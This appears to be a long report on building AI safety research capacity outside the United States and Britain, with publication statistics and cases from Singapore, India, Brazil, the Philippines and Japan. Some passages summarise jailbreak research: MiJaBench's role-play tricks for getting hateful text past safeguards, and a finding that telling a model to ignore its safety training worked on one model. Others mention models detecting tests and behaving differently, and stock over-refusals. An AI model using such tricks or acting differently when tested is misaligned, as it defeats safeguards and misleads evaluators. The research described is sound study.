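# Building AI safety research capacity outside the United States and the United Kingdom

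## What AI safety research capacity is and where it is found today

Technical AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems reliable, controllable and understandable, and how to measure the dangers they pose. Most organisations that specialise in it are based in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Ministries, foundations, universities and volunteers elsewhere are now trying to start such research in their own countries. Work on AI law and policy is a separate field that needs different people.

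AI safety research includes several kinds of work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda from Singapore's government-backed AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), covers how to assess risk and how to specify, build and check systems that people can trust. Some researchers run structured tests called evaluations, which can resemble security tests. In 2026, Singapore AISI brought together people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to probe AI apps for leaks of private data, in English and regional languages. They found that the apps behaved inconsistently and that protection across languages was inadequate. The institute and its South Korean counterpart also tested whether AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, could do routine work without leaking data. Interpretability researchers try to trace which of a model's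 internal computations produce a given answer. Others work on alignment training, which adjusts how a model learns so that it does what its developers and users intend.

Research capacity is a country's lasting ability to do such work. The term comes from development aid, and aid specialists have never agreed on its meaning. Researchers at the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine reviewed 172 publications for the school's guide for funders, *Effective research capacity strengthening*, and found 25 definitions, none of them cited by more than three papers. *What is research capacity strengthening (RCS)?*, by UKCDR, a group of British funders of development research, gives a serviceable definition: the ability of individuals, institutions and systems to do and use good research "efficiently, effectively and sustainably". Sustainability is the most important part. A country that hosts a summer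 school on AI safety has research capacity only if the students can find a supervisor and a salary the year after.

For AI safety that ability has six parts: people, supervisors, paid posts, computing power, access to models, and institutions that hold the rest together.

There is rarely a shortage of people who want to do AI safety research. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Senior researchers, who can set a research direction and supervise others, are harder to find because they need years of experience in a field that barely existed a decade ago. Paid research posts also have to compete with company salaries. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary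 at OpenAI.

Computing power is a constraint even in rich countries. *Singapore's AI Ecosystem* (Verstappen, 2025), a Dutch government study based on interviews with researchers, officials and business leaders, reports that Singapore has little land for data centres and a climate that makes cooling them expensive. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, took more than 100,000 specialised chips in 2025, so no university can do it. Safety researchers seldom need to train these models, but many want to study them, and companies keep their best models closed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that without access to them "it feels like the work you're doing is less relevant". Researchers can still work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download.

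Institutions are the easiest part of research capacity for governments to supply. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) includes an assessment of 24 countries' readiness to govern advanced AI, based on public information up to August 2026. Most of the 24 did relatively well on institutions and organisation and worse on technical safety and evaluation. Readiness to govern differs from research capacity, but the same pattern is plausible for both, since a government can create an office by decree but has to recruit researchers one at a time.

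### Who publishes

The broadest count of who does safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. Its analysts labelled a sample of articles by hand, wrote rules that matched those labels well enough, and used the rules to train a classifier. They then ran the classifier on the English-language AI articles in a very large academic database. An article counts for a country if at least one author lists an organisation there, so a paper with authors at American and Japanese organisations counts once for each country.

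| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 | 4% |
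| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 19% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 32.0 | 99 or fewer | under 9% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 25.5 | 100 | 10% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 26.9 | 99 or fewer | under 11% |
| Singapore | 931 or fewer | not listed | not listed | 165 | over 17% |

"Highly cited" means among the 10% of articles with the most citations in their year of publication. ETO lists only the top ten countries on each measure, so some cells give an upper limit instead of an exact number. The last column is each country's number of highly cited articles divided by its total number of articles. A country whose articles received an average level of citations would be near 10%.

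These estimates cover a deliberately wide field. ETO's definition includes research on robustness to corrupted data, explainability and unwanted bias in AI systems of any kind, even credit-scoring programs, and excludes most research on policy and privacy. ETO's *Documentation* urges caution about the figures for China because the count misses articles published only in Chinese. Comparisons with earlier releases are also unreliable. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the United States' share of safety articles at 30% for 2018–2023, against 21% in the newer data, but ETO revised its records of where authors work between the two releases, so the drop may be weak evidence of a change in American research.

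India's annual output grew almost sixteenfold in five years, and its six-year total is close to Germany's and Britain's. Its articles average 13 citations, the lowest of the ten countries in the table, partly because many are recent and have had little time to collect citations. But only 4% of India's articles are on the highly cited list, which corrects for age.

This growth draws on a large pool of AI researchers. Indian researchers wrote about 10% of all AI publications in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent, ranked India second in the world by number of AI authors and inventors, according to ThePrint's (2026) report on Stanford University's AI Index. India therefore has many people who can write machine learning papers and have begun to choose safety topics, but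 it seems to have too few senior researchers whose questions others take up.

Singapore has the opposite profile. It published no more than 931 safety articles, but 165 of them were highly cited, and almost half of those had an author at Nanyang Technological University. Verstappen's interviewees attributed the general strength of AI research there to ample state funding that is fairly easy to obtain, a long-term national plan that one of them described as "a direction, rather than steering", and excellent universities a short distance apart. They also complained of scarce computing power and data, and of technology companies that outbid universities for staff. Singapore's capacity lies in a few strong groups with steady funding, so it would presumably suffer more than India's if a handful of people left.

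Citations are a crude measure of research capacity. An article with one author in Singapore and five in California counts in full for Singapore, so the country's total may partly reflect its choice of collaborators. Counting papers by first author removes that problem. *Whose fairness?* (2026) does this for the neighbouring field of AI bias and shows large gaps between countries. American first authors account for 48.7% of the papers, while China has 51 papers, the United Kingdom 47 and India 20.

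### How fast the field is growing, and from where

Specialists in advanced AI would not count much of ETO's total as part of their field. A narrower count covers the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified each of the 55,794 papers they accepted between 2019 and the summer of 2026, by title and abstract, as AI safety or a related category such as fairness or general reliability. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 101 in 2023 (1.5%), 370 in 2024 (4.2%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with that year's NeurIPS still to come.

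In a separate count, *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language technology and on AI ethics. They put safety at 0.5% of papers in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025, close to the three-conference figures of 0.7% and 6.1%. Both counts used language models to read abstracts, so they may share some errors, but these are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

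Most of the rise came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. A second search of the three-conference papers checked their opening pages and acknowledgements for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers mentioned at least one. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did. The yearly total grew by 945 papers, and about 800 of these came from researchers with no visible link to the dedicated field. The search misses some links, such as a mentor thanked deep in an appendix, so the real figure is somewhat lower, but the error would have to be large to change the finding that most of the growth came from outside the field.

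That ought to encourage a country with good computer science departments but no safety institute, because many of the new papers come from people much like those it already employs. However, the count does not show which countries the papers come from. It also covers only papers accepted by the conferences, where some kinds of safety work barely appear. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers over the whole period, while AI control, the study of how to keep an untrusted AI system from doing damage, accounts for 9. Specialised organisations publish much of the work on such topics as reports and online posts.

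People working on AI safety are harder to count than papers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most recent headcount, estimating that about 600 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work in September 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It lists technical organisations found with the help of an AI search tool and estimates the staff of each from its website. The UK AI Security Institute in London (50 people), Anthropic in San Francisco (40) and METR, a testing organisation in Berkeley (31), together make up about a fifth of the technical total.

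The estimate is best read as the number of people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, commented under the post that it leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who do safety work under other names. He put his own centre's technical staff at 18, where the list had 10. The technical list has only one Chinese entry, a group of ten at Peking University, although ETO credits China with 6,772 articles. A ministry will conclude that almost nobody outside the Bay Area and London does this research if it looks only at the headcount, and that it already has a thriving field if it looks only at ETO's table.

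### Two strategies and the people who pursue them

There are two broad ways to build capacity. Concentration puts most of the money into a few outstanding researchers or one flagship institute. Broad training teaches many people through courses, small grants and fellowships, and lets the best emerge. Fellowships are paid, supervised research placements that last a few months and are meant to lead to a job in the field. Singapore's record resembles the intended result of concentration, and India's resembles the early stage of broad training. But neither country set out to test a strategy for AI safety, and India's growth owes more to the size of its AI workforce than to any safety course.

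The strategies available for building research capacity tend to depend on who is building it. Ministries can commit money for years, as Singapore does through its five-year research plans, and a number of governments have founded AI safety institutes. Universities control the posts and the students. Foundations move faster, but there are few of them. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. In the three-conference count, 120 papers acknowledge its support, while the next philanthropic funder appears in 10. Volunteers run reading groups and courses, sometimes with almost no money, as organisers in Nigeria do for researchers and officials, but they lack the means to pursue a strategy of concentration.

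### Whether to spread the field at all

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an essay in favour of spreading AI safety research to more cities, lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the cities where most of the talent gathers, and gives honourable mentions to five more. Of these ten, only Toronto and Singapore are outside the United States and the United Kingdom. Some people in the field doubt that research capacity should spread.

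The essay's main argument is that AI safety loses much of its potential senior talent, the kind it most lacks, if it hires only people willing to relocate. Many safety jobs require or favour relocation, which is far easier for a recent graduate than for a forty-year-old engineer with a family and a mortgage.

The other argument is that geographic concentration narrows the field's ideas. In London and the Bay Area, funders, researchers and company staff often share offices, friends and sometimes homes, and Transformer describes how this can let a few favoured topics dominate. It cites a group of researchers who fear that work on scheming, the possibility that AI systems secretly pursue aims of their own, is repeating the mistakes of ape-language research fifty years ago, because a small set of like-minded people writes most of the papers and may over-interpret what it sees. Location also affects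 which harms researchers look for. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, 11% mention harms that affect society directly, against 78% of ethics papers, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Building institutes abroad would not fix this by itself, since they can copy Berkeley's priorities. But testers from 14 countries found weak protection across languages in AI apps, a flaw that an English-speaking team could easily miss.

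Concentrating researchers in a few places also has benefits. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that a researcher who already knows an applicant doesn't have to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the London testing group Apollo Research, also told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, so researchers lose a lot when ideas reach them slowly. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* acknowledges that if clustering makes everyone in the cluster better, a new hub that draws people away could do net harm. It also acknowledges that a hub costs money and takes up the time of capable founders who could be doing something else. Hubs are hard to start, too, because researchers are slow to gather in a city without a shared office, and nobody wants to open one where there are no researchers.

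None of these writers measured the effects they describe, and the essay's candidates for new hubs are all in North America, where a researcher can often move to San Francisco without a visa. For other countries, the disagreement depends mostly on whom a new centre would recruit. If it hires people who would otherwise have gone to London or Berkeley, scattering them may hurt the field more than it helps the country. But a centre can also hire people who would not have moved, such as a forty-year-old engineer or a professor whose students have just started to write about safety, without taking anyone from the existing hubs.

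## Taking stock of a country and choosing research questions

Whether a new centre can hire people who would not have moved abroad depends on what the country already has. A ministry or funder needs to know who could do or supervise the research, who would pay them, which computers and AI models they could use, and which languages or uses of AI the main centres neglect. It can learn most of this in a few weeks from conference proceedings, job listings and phone calls.

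### What to count

Taking stock of a country starts with its researchers. National paper totals such as ETO's are a poor guide because a paper counts toward a country's total if it has even one author there. A better method is to list the senior authors at local institutions who have published at the main machine learning and language technology conferences in the last three years, then ask each of them whether they have supervised a safety paper and would take on a student to write another.

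A country with no machine learning groups can rule out experimental research for some years, though it may have engineers and lawyers who can work on questions about chips and regulation. A country with such groups but no safety supervisors would need to recruit a senior researcher from abroad before starting its own doctoral programme or research institute. Without one, it can still find supervisors abroad who will work by video call, or persuade a group in a neighbouring field to take up a safety question.

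WhiteBox Research, a non-profit in Manila, ran into the shortage of supervisors when it began training newcomers in interpretability. Its funding request, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, argued that the subject suits beginners because experiments give them quick feedback. Co-founder Brian Tan reported that the first course, in 2024, had 53 applicants and accepted 13, with an average age of 21. A few weeks later the founders were still looking for two to four experienced researchers to each supervise one or two students online for about 45 minutes a week.

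The next step is to count the posts that employers will pay for in the coming year, which are usually far fewer than the organisations that express an interest. Universities and government institutes are the obvious places to ask, but companies that need to test AI before they use it may also hire. In Singapore, a government test programme has covered 30 AI applications from 14 sectors since February 2025, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. Foreign research organisations sometimes open local offices too, as the American group FAR.AI did in Singapore in 2026.

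A country with almost no paid posts can rule out a large training programme, because the graduates would have no jobs to go to. Esa Koskinen, in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, describes about a dozen personal contacts who came to Japan, did six months of independent safety research, found no funding and left the field. The account is first-hand, but Koskinen has an interest in the funding as volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, one of the groups that need it.

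The best measure of a country's computing power for this work is how many hours its researchers can get on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Counting a national supercomputer can overstate the total, since it may be closed to them. An essay on Africa that Brookings, an American think tank, published in early 2025 cites a study of data scientists on the African platform Zindi. Only 1% had GPUs on site, and 4% paid for them online, mostly with no more than $1,000 a month to spend. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools. Researchers with so little computing power can't train a large model, but they may still be able to test one.

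Access to models is separate from access to computing power. Anyone with a bank card can usually buy ordinary access to a closed model, but studying its inner workings or a version without safeguards requires the company's consent. Sienka Dounia, an alignment researcher in an African programme called ILINA, says in the essay that companies are sceptical when he asks for access. The essay suggests that African researchers develop expertise that companies lack, such as testing in African languages, and offer it in exchange for access.

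The last count is of neglected languages and uses. A language qualifies if few safety tests exist in it and the country has native speakers with enough training to judge a model's answers. An industry can also qualify, such as the outsourced office and call-centre work that employs many people in the Philippines. The count should include a literature search, because gaps close quickly. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), a set of tests for models in European Portuguese, includes 939 harmful requests that its developers translated from English because they knew of no Portuguese test of safeguards. Two months earlier, a Brazilian group had released such a test with almost 18,000 Portuguese prompts.

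### Which research needs which access

Much safety research needs less equipment than newcomers expect.

| What researchers have | Questions they can study |
|---|---|
| Laptops and public documents | How export rules classify AI chips; which tests a law could require |
| Paid online access to models | Whether models refuse harmful requests in local languages; whether AI applications leak data; whether automatic graders agree with native speakers |
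| Open-weight models and a few GPUs | How small models work inside; whether further training strips out their safeguards or strengthens them |
| A large computing cluster | How a model changes when its developers filter dangerous material out of the training data |
| A company's permission | How far developers can trust the AI systems that supervise their other AI systems; how people misuse a closed model in practice |

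Research on open-weight models is a worthwhile alternative to work on closed ones. Singapore AISI's 2026 agenda puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. It also treats them as a safety problem in their own right, since users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. A university with a few GPUs can study how quickly retraining removes safeguards and whether any survive. Filtering the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove, according to the agenda, but testing it properly means training a model from scratch, which few universities can afford.

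Some questions can't be studied without a company's help. Developers now use AI for much of their internal safety testing and supervision, and according to the agenda, staff may struggle to understand the resulting system. Outsiders can't examine it without the developer's permission. A country that wants to work on such questions needs an agreement with a developer before it hires anyone, and a government is more likely to get one than a university is.

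### Brazil and the testing of refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but mostly in English. As evidence of the result, *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in languages with little training text as in languages with plenty.

Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil tested, in English and Portuguese, whether a model that refuses to write hate speech about one group also refuses when the target is another. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) introduces MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 test prompts, 25,981 in English and 17,980 in Portuguese. The prompts target 16 minority groups, with about 2,000 prompts per group in each language where the group appears.

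Every prompt began as a hateful statement from an existing collection in the same language. The researchers avoided translation because insults depend on culture. A remark about watermelon, for example, can be a racial slur in the United States but have no such meaning in Portuguese. An open-weight model, Qwen-3-235B, then turned each statement into an attack by placing it in one of 21 kinds of setting, such as history or science fiction, and adding one of four tricks for getting past safeguards, such as asking the tested model to play a character. The tricks were the same for all the targeted groups, so a difference in refusals should come from which group was targeted.

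The researchers ran the prompts on 14 models released in 2024 and 2025 and collected 615,454 answers. Three large models voted on whether each answer was safe. To check the voting, three bilingual specialists labelled 2,112 answers by hand, and the vote matched their labels 90.5% of the time.

The share of attacks that a single model refused varied by up to 42% depending on the target. On average, models refused English attacks on Black people 12.3 percentage points more often than attacks in general, and attacks on disabled people 8.1 points less often. The order of the groups was similar in Portuguese, but the gaps were smaller, at 4.9 points above average and 4.1 below. Brito and colleagues suspect that models learn which groups feature most in American debate rather than a general idea of harm, though they didn't test this by changing the training data.

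Making a model larger didn't solve the problem. Refusals rose from 2% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 to 16% in the 32-billion-parameter version. In the larger version, they reached 31% for attacks on Black people but only 7% for attacks on people with mental disabilities and 8% for attacks on people with physical disabilities.

The group also tried to fix the problem by training a small Llama model to prefer refusals. They left out every prompt about Native Americans, but the model's refusal rate on those prompts still rose from 32% to 73%. This is encouraging because it suggests that safety training can help protect a group missing from the training data. However, MiJaBench has no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, and the trained model may simply have become more likely to refuse any prompt.

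Models that refuse too much are a problem in languages other than English. *IndicJR* (2026), a test of models in South Asian languages, includes a review of 100 answers to harmless tasks. The reviewers found nothing unsafe but did find stock refusals, some in English and some wrongly claiming that the user had supplied no text.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of seven African languages, adds harmless prompts and a third label, "deflected", for answers that neither help nor refuse, usually because the model seems not to have understood. Fewer refusals therefore don't always mean more harmful help. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 76% of harmful prompts in English and 54% in the African languages, but it gave harmful help in only about 2% of cases in both, and the rest were mostly deflections. Harmful help rose from 14% in English to 33% in the African languages for Claude Haiku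 4.5, and from 6% to 9% for GPT-5.2, while Grok 4.3 gave less harmful help in the African languages than in English. The old rule that models are less safe in rarer languages no longer holds for every developer, so a country that chooses this question should expect the gap to differ from model to model.

Native speakers remain essential. Three per language checked a sample of 1,500 answers, and the automatic grader agreed with them less often in languages with fewer resources. But Akinode and colleagues work at Mila and McGill University in Montreal and at Microsoft, while the people who wrote the original African prompts were data collectors in Nigeria. A country can therefore supply the language, the cultural knowledge and much of the labour for a good paper and still have no research supervisor afterwards. In Goiás, by contrast, local people also chose the research question.

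### Singapore and the testing of AI systems

Singapore chose a field that suited its economy. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026) that the country "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI" and would compete on trust instead. It wants hospitals, banks and transport operators to use AI deeply, which they will do only if they believe the systems are reliable. When the government urges companies to get their systems tested, they ask which testers they can trust, so Singapore is launching a scheme to accredit private testers.

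This gives research on testing customers at home, which few safety topics have. Those customers may not want much research, though. A bank that hires someone to check its chatbot for data leaks is buying a service, and a testing firm can do well for years without doing original research. Teo also argued that researchers and companies should prefer a well-governed place to work, but offered no evidence that they do.

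More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and produced a research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It covered three areas: how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. A second meeting, in May 2026, had participants from 13 countries. The updated agenda added society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also gave more weight to open-weight models and to the tendency of some models to detect tests and behave differently during them.

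The agenda is international, not a national plan for Singapore. Its steering committee includes scientists from Montreal, Berkeley, Beijing and Shanghai, and it covers far more than Singapore could study. Other countries can use it as a list of open problems to compare with their own stocktake. A country with linguists and little computing power could start with the agenda's proposals for safety tests across many languages, or for better documented and more reproducible tests.

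The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) brings researchers together to work on parts of such an agenda. In *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*, SASH offered three months of supervised research from September to December 2026, with a stipend of S$5,000 a month, housing and up to US$30,000 of computing power per project. The computing budget comes to as much as US$10,000 a month, ten times what most of the African data scientists who rent GPUs could afford. The mentors came from Oxford, the National University of Singapore and two leading Chinese universities, Tsinghua and Fudan.

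Singapore's most distinctive asset may be its links to both China and the West. Neo Research, a lab connected to SASH, runs safety tests first developed for Western models on Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* calls it one of the few independent groups to do so systematically. Neo Research found that a three-year-old trick, telling a model to ignore its safety training, worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6. A larger country could copy Singapore's accreditation scheme, but these links would be harder to reproduce.

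### The Philippines and technical governance

The Philippines has little computing power and no developer of frontier models, but it is negotiating to host data centres at a site that would be the first physical hub of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on the AI supply chain. Legislators expect the site to draw about three gigawatts of power. In *Building compute governance capacity for the Philippines Pax Silica hub*, the volunteer group Safe AI Philippines and a partner organisation asked for $10,000 to $50,000 to examine whether Philippine law could be used to track the chips there. Both groups work on technical governance, the technical side of making AI rules enforceable.

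The groups found that the country's export-control list rates chips by their speed at 64-bit calculations, which are more precise than most AI work needs. The list is meant to cover powerful chips and controls those that score 70 or more, but Nvidia's H100, a powerful AI chip, scores about 20. The newer B200 is several times better for AI but scores about 12, because its designers gave up high-precision speed for faster low-precision arithmetic. They proposed listing AI chips by the manufacturers' classification codes, which a government committee could do without a new law.

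One person reached that finding from a quick reading of the regulations. It shows how much a country can do without GPUs, and it answers a question that researchers in Berkeley would probably never have asked. However, the proposal is a pitch to funders, and its further claim that better chip rules would make an American–Chinese agreement on AI more likely is speculative.

Most of the other Philippine work is closer to policy than to technical research. AI Safety Diliman, whose president is also involved in Safe AI Philippines, trained a first group of governance fellows who presented their projects in May 2026. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) describes a study of how AI is changing outsourced office work and another on turning safety principles into law. A third project, the only one of the three that evaluates AI models, tested whether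 the wording and language of a question affect the stance chatbots take on the impeachment of Vice-President Sara Duterte.

The groups have gained political access quickly. Safe AI Philippines is one of ten civil society organisations advising a working group of the House of Representatives on an AI bill. UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* reports that researchers from the University of the Philippines also presented at the working group's meeting on 13 July 2026. In *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, Yanro Ferrer, one of the first fellows, argues that the country should base its AI laws on its place in the AI supply chain instead of copying foreign ones. He thinks sector agencies could begin assessing the risks of AI in use without waiting for a statute.

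A government that wants advice on AI rules could get a lot from groups like these for very little money. It would not get laboratories or people who can supervise experiments, so it should count advisory and experimental capacity separately.

### Money first or a niche first

In 2026, two people who work on AI safety in Tokyo disagreed about what was limiting the field in Japan. Koskinen thinks it is a lack of money. Japanese groups run mostly on volunteers, and Koskinen estimates that they could hire about 35 researchers in 2027 if funders closed a $2.1 million gap. A research engineer at a company that works for Japan's government AI safety institute replied that this is only partly true. He thinks money helps only countries that have already chosen what to work on, as Singapore and the Philippines have.

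The engineer and Koskinen disagree most sharply about what would make a good researcher move to Japan. The engineer thinks nobody will leave a job for a country whose research aims are unclear, whatever the pay. Koskinen reports talking to dozens of people in the field who would rather live in Japan than in London or the United States if they could see how to get funding.

The engineer's own examples are inconclusive. Singapore chose a niche, but it was never short of money. It plans to spend more than US$779 million on public AI research up to 2030, according to The Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026), and its national centre for research on trustworthy technology has a $50 million grant, according to Singapore AISI's *About us*. When FAR.AI opened its Singapore office, its chief growth officer credited the country's "technical ambition,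 institutional depth, and serious commitment to responsible AI", according to FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026). Either money or a clear purpose could have produced that impression.

The Philippine groups are a better test because they had almost no money when they chose their niche. They won a hearing in the legislature, but they are still asking for enough to pay volunteers for a few more hours. WhiteBox Research had an even narrower niche and some funding, but in spring 2024 it had only enough money to last until July or August. A well-chosen question seems to bring attention without much money, but by itself it seems to do little to create lasting jobs.

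Money also achieves little without a purpose. Japan's government institute has a budget of about $56 million, but Koskinen says it runs no grant programme and struggles to let talented people make good use of the money. This counts against the claim that lack of money is the constraint, although Koskinen's point is that the money never reaches the people who would do the research.

Brazil's case fits neither account. Brito and colleagues had posts at a public university, experience from an earlier collection of toxic Portuguese text, and money from a science ministry programme for a project on "digital human" technology. They had no national safety strategy or grant from a safety funder. Salaries came first, but they weren't set aside for AI safety, and the researchers chose the question themselves.

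Choosing a research question takes a few weeks, so a group needn't wait for funding to do it, and a proposal with a specific question is easier to judge. But funders shouldn't withhold salaries until a ministry has written a national strategy, because a single group that already has paid staff can come up with good questions.

### Joining, building in parallel or reshaping

A country's choice of niche also reflects a view of how it should relate to the main centres. A Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work in Latin America in 2026 describes three approaches. A country can fit in by preparing its people for the fellowships, laboratories and think tanks of the United States and Europe. It can build parallel institutions, with its own models and computing power, on the theory that nobody can shape a technology they don't possess. Or it can reshape the agenda by adapting methods from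 the main centres to answer its own questions. He compares the third approach to the "cultural cannibalism" of Brazil's modernist writers in the 1920s, who wanted to digest foreign influences instead of copying or rejecting them.

The stocktake limits which option a country can choose. Fitting in requires little more than able students and is the only quick option for a country without supervisors, but the students may not come back. Building in parallel requires a lot of money and computing power, and it may not produce any safety research. The most prominent Latin American example is LatamGPT, a model that Chile's national AI centre developed with partners across the region, and the Brazilian author could find no systematic safety tests of it. Reshaping requires local supervisors and something the main centres lack, such as a language.

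MiJaBench is the author's main example of reshaping. The Goiás group took a method from American laboratories, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and applied it to Portuguese and to groups that matter in Brazil. The work also revealed a fault in how models behave in English. The author's preference for this approach is reasonable but may not suit everyone. A student who wants to work on controlling systems more capable than people may find no local supervisor or suitable model, and a fellowship abroad could be the better choice.

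### Does work on catastrophic risk displace present harms?

Some critics, in a tradition associated with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, object to the whole enterprise. They argue that talk of AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe draws attention, money and legitimacy away from people whom AI systems already harm. The objection is especially strong in countries where the main worries are surveillance, lost jobs and dependence on foreign technology. It may seem perverse for a ministry that can afford only one research programme to devote it to dangers that foreign companies might create later.

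The Brazilian author takes the objection seriously but thinks the two sets of worries overlap. He points to gradual disempowerment, an idea Kulveit and colleagues developed in 2025. They argue that people could lose control of the future without a sudden takeover, as AI steadily makes human participation less necessary to the economy, culture and the state. Latin Americans who have long worried about dependence on foreign powers would recognise this process, even if they had never worried about superintelligence.

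This reply only partly succeeds. It shows that the two camps can share a concern, which may help them work together. It doesn't show that they would fund the same research, and the critics' complaint is largely about where money and attention go. For example, testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't help a worker unfairly dismissed by an automated system.

Some questions serve both purposes. MiJaBench measures hate speech against disabled people, a present harm, and also shows that a safeguard can work in one case and fail in a nearly identical one, which matters for any dangerous request. The 2026 Singapore agenda covers sexual abuse images and chatbots that encourage vulnerable users' harmful beliefs, as well as loss of control. A country that starts with such questions can postpone much of the argument.

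Whether displacement happens also depends on where the money and people come from. The Brookings essay says that African AI funding goes mostly to health, farming and education, with little interest in safety, so there other work crowds out safety. It advises safety researchers to seek some of the development money by explaining how unsafe AI could undermine those projects. New money from a foreign foundation takes nothing from a local budget. But if the only senior researcher who studies biased welfare systems moves to a better-paid post on frontier models, the critics are right about that country. A stocktake that lists supervisors by name would reveal this risk before anyone makes the offer.

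## Concentration: building around a few strong researchers

A stocktake may turn up dozens of able students and only one or two people who could supervise them. A funder who chooses concentration starts with those one or two, or recruits a few more, and gives them enough money and freedom to build a group. The group is then supposed to train the country's next supervisors.

### How one researcher becomes a group

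Scientists differ greatly in how much they publish. Alfred Lotka observed in 1926 that 6% of physicists wrote more than half of all physics papers, and *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) reports that the imbalance has lasted. A country that can find and keep a few such researchers can get a lot of research from a small budget. But by the time a researcher's publication record stands out, foreign universities and companies have noticed it too.

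Where strong researchers work seems to matter less than it did. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2013), in *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science*, found that the top fifth of evolutionary biology departments produced about 75% of the field's citation-weighted papers in 1980 and about 60% in 2000, while the share produced by the top fifth of individuals rose. The study covers one field over twenty years, but it is good news for a country without a famous university.

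Senior researchers also attract and train juniors. A student choosing a doctoral programme looks for a supervisor whose reference will count later. In AI safety, where applicants are plentiful and supervisors scarce, one well-known researcher can fill a programme. The supervisor then teaches things that are hard to learn from a course, such as which questions an experiment can answer and when to abandon it. After about five years, a few of the students can supervise others and the country has some lasting capacity, but many grants end before then.

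A group also needs a minimum size. One with a professor and two students could end if the professor took another job. Experimental safety work requires several skills, including designing tests, keeping code running on rented chips, and catching statistical errors. As a rule of thumb, a group could have three senior researchers with three juniors each, so that losing one senior would remove only a third of its supervision. That makes twelve people, compared with ten in the safety group at Peking University. A theoretical group could manage with fewer.

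### Where to find senior researchers

A country can hire seniors from abroad, bring home its own emigrants, or persuade established local scientists to take up AI safety.

Hiring researchers from abroad is the most expensive option. Ajay, the Tokyo research engineer, writes that no middle power in Asia can match American or Chinese salaries for technical staff. Foreign researchers also want to know what will happen after their first contract ends.

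Emigrants usually need less persuading to move back, because they speak the language and may have parents or friends in the country. They also bring contacts from the places they worked. But there may be very few of them in a field this young, and the most successful have the least reason to return.

Persuading an established local scientist to take up safety research is the cheapest route. A professor of computer security or statistics already has a salary, students and the university's trust, so a funder may only need to pay for a lighter teaching load and a postdoctoral researcher who knows the safety literature. Most of the recent growth in safety papers came from people with no visible link to the specialised field, so many scientists are already making this move without a programme. Some professors may simply relabel old work, so a funder can ask for a specific safety question and the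 name of the student who will work on it.

### Stars who were dismissed, died or moved

It is hard to measure what a star scientist adds to a group, because stars tend to join groups that are already improving. Economists have therefore looked for events that removed or moved stars for reasons unrelated to the group's progress.

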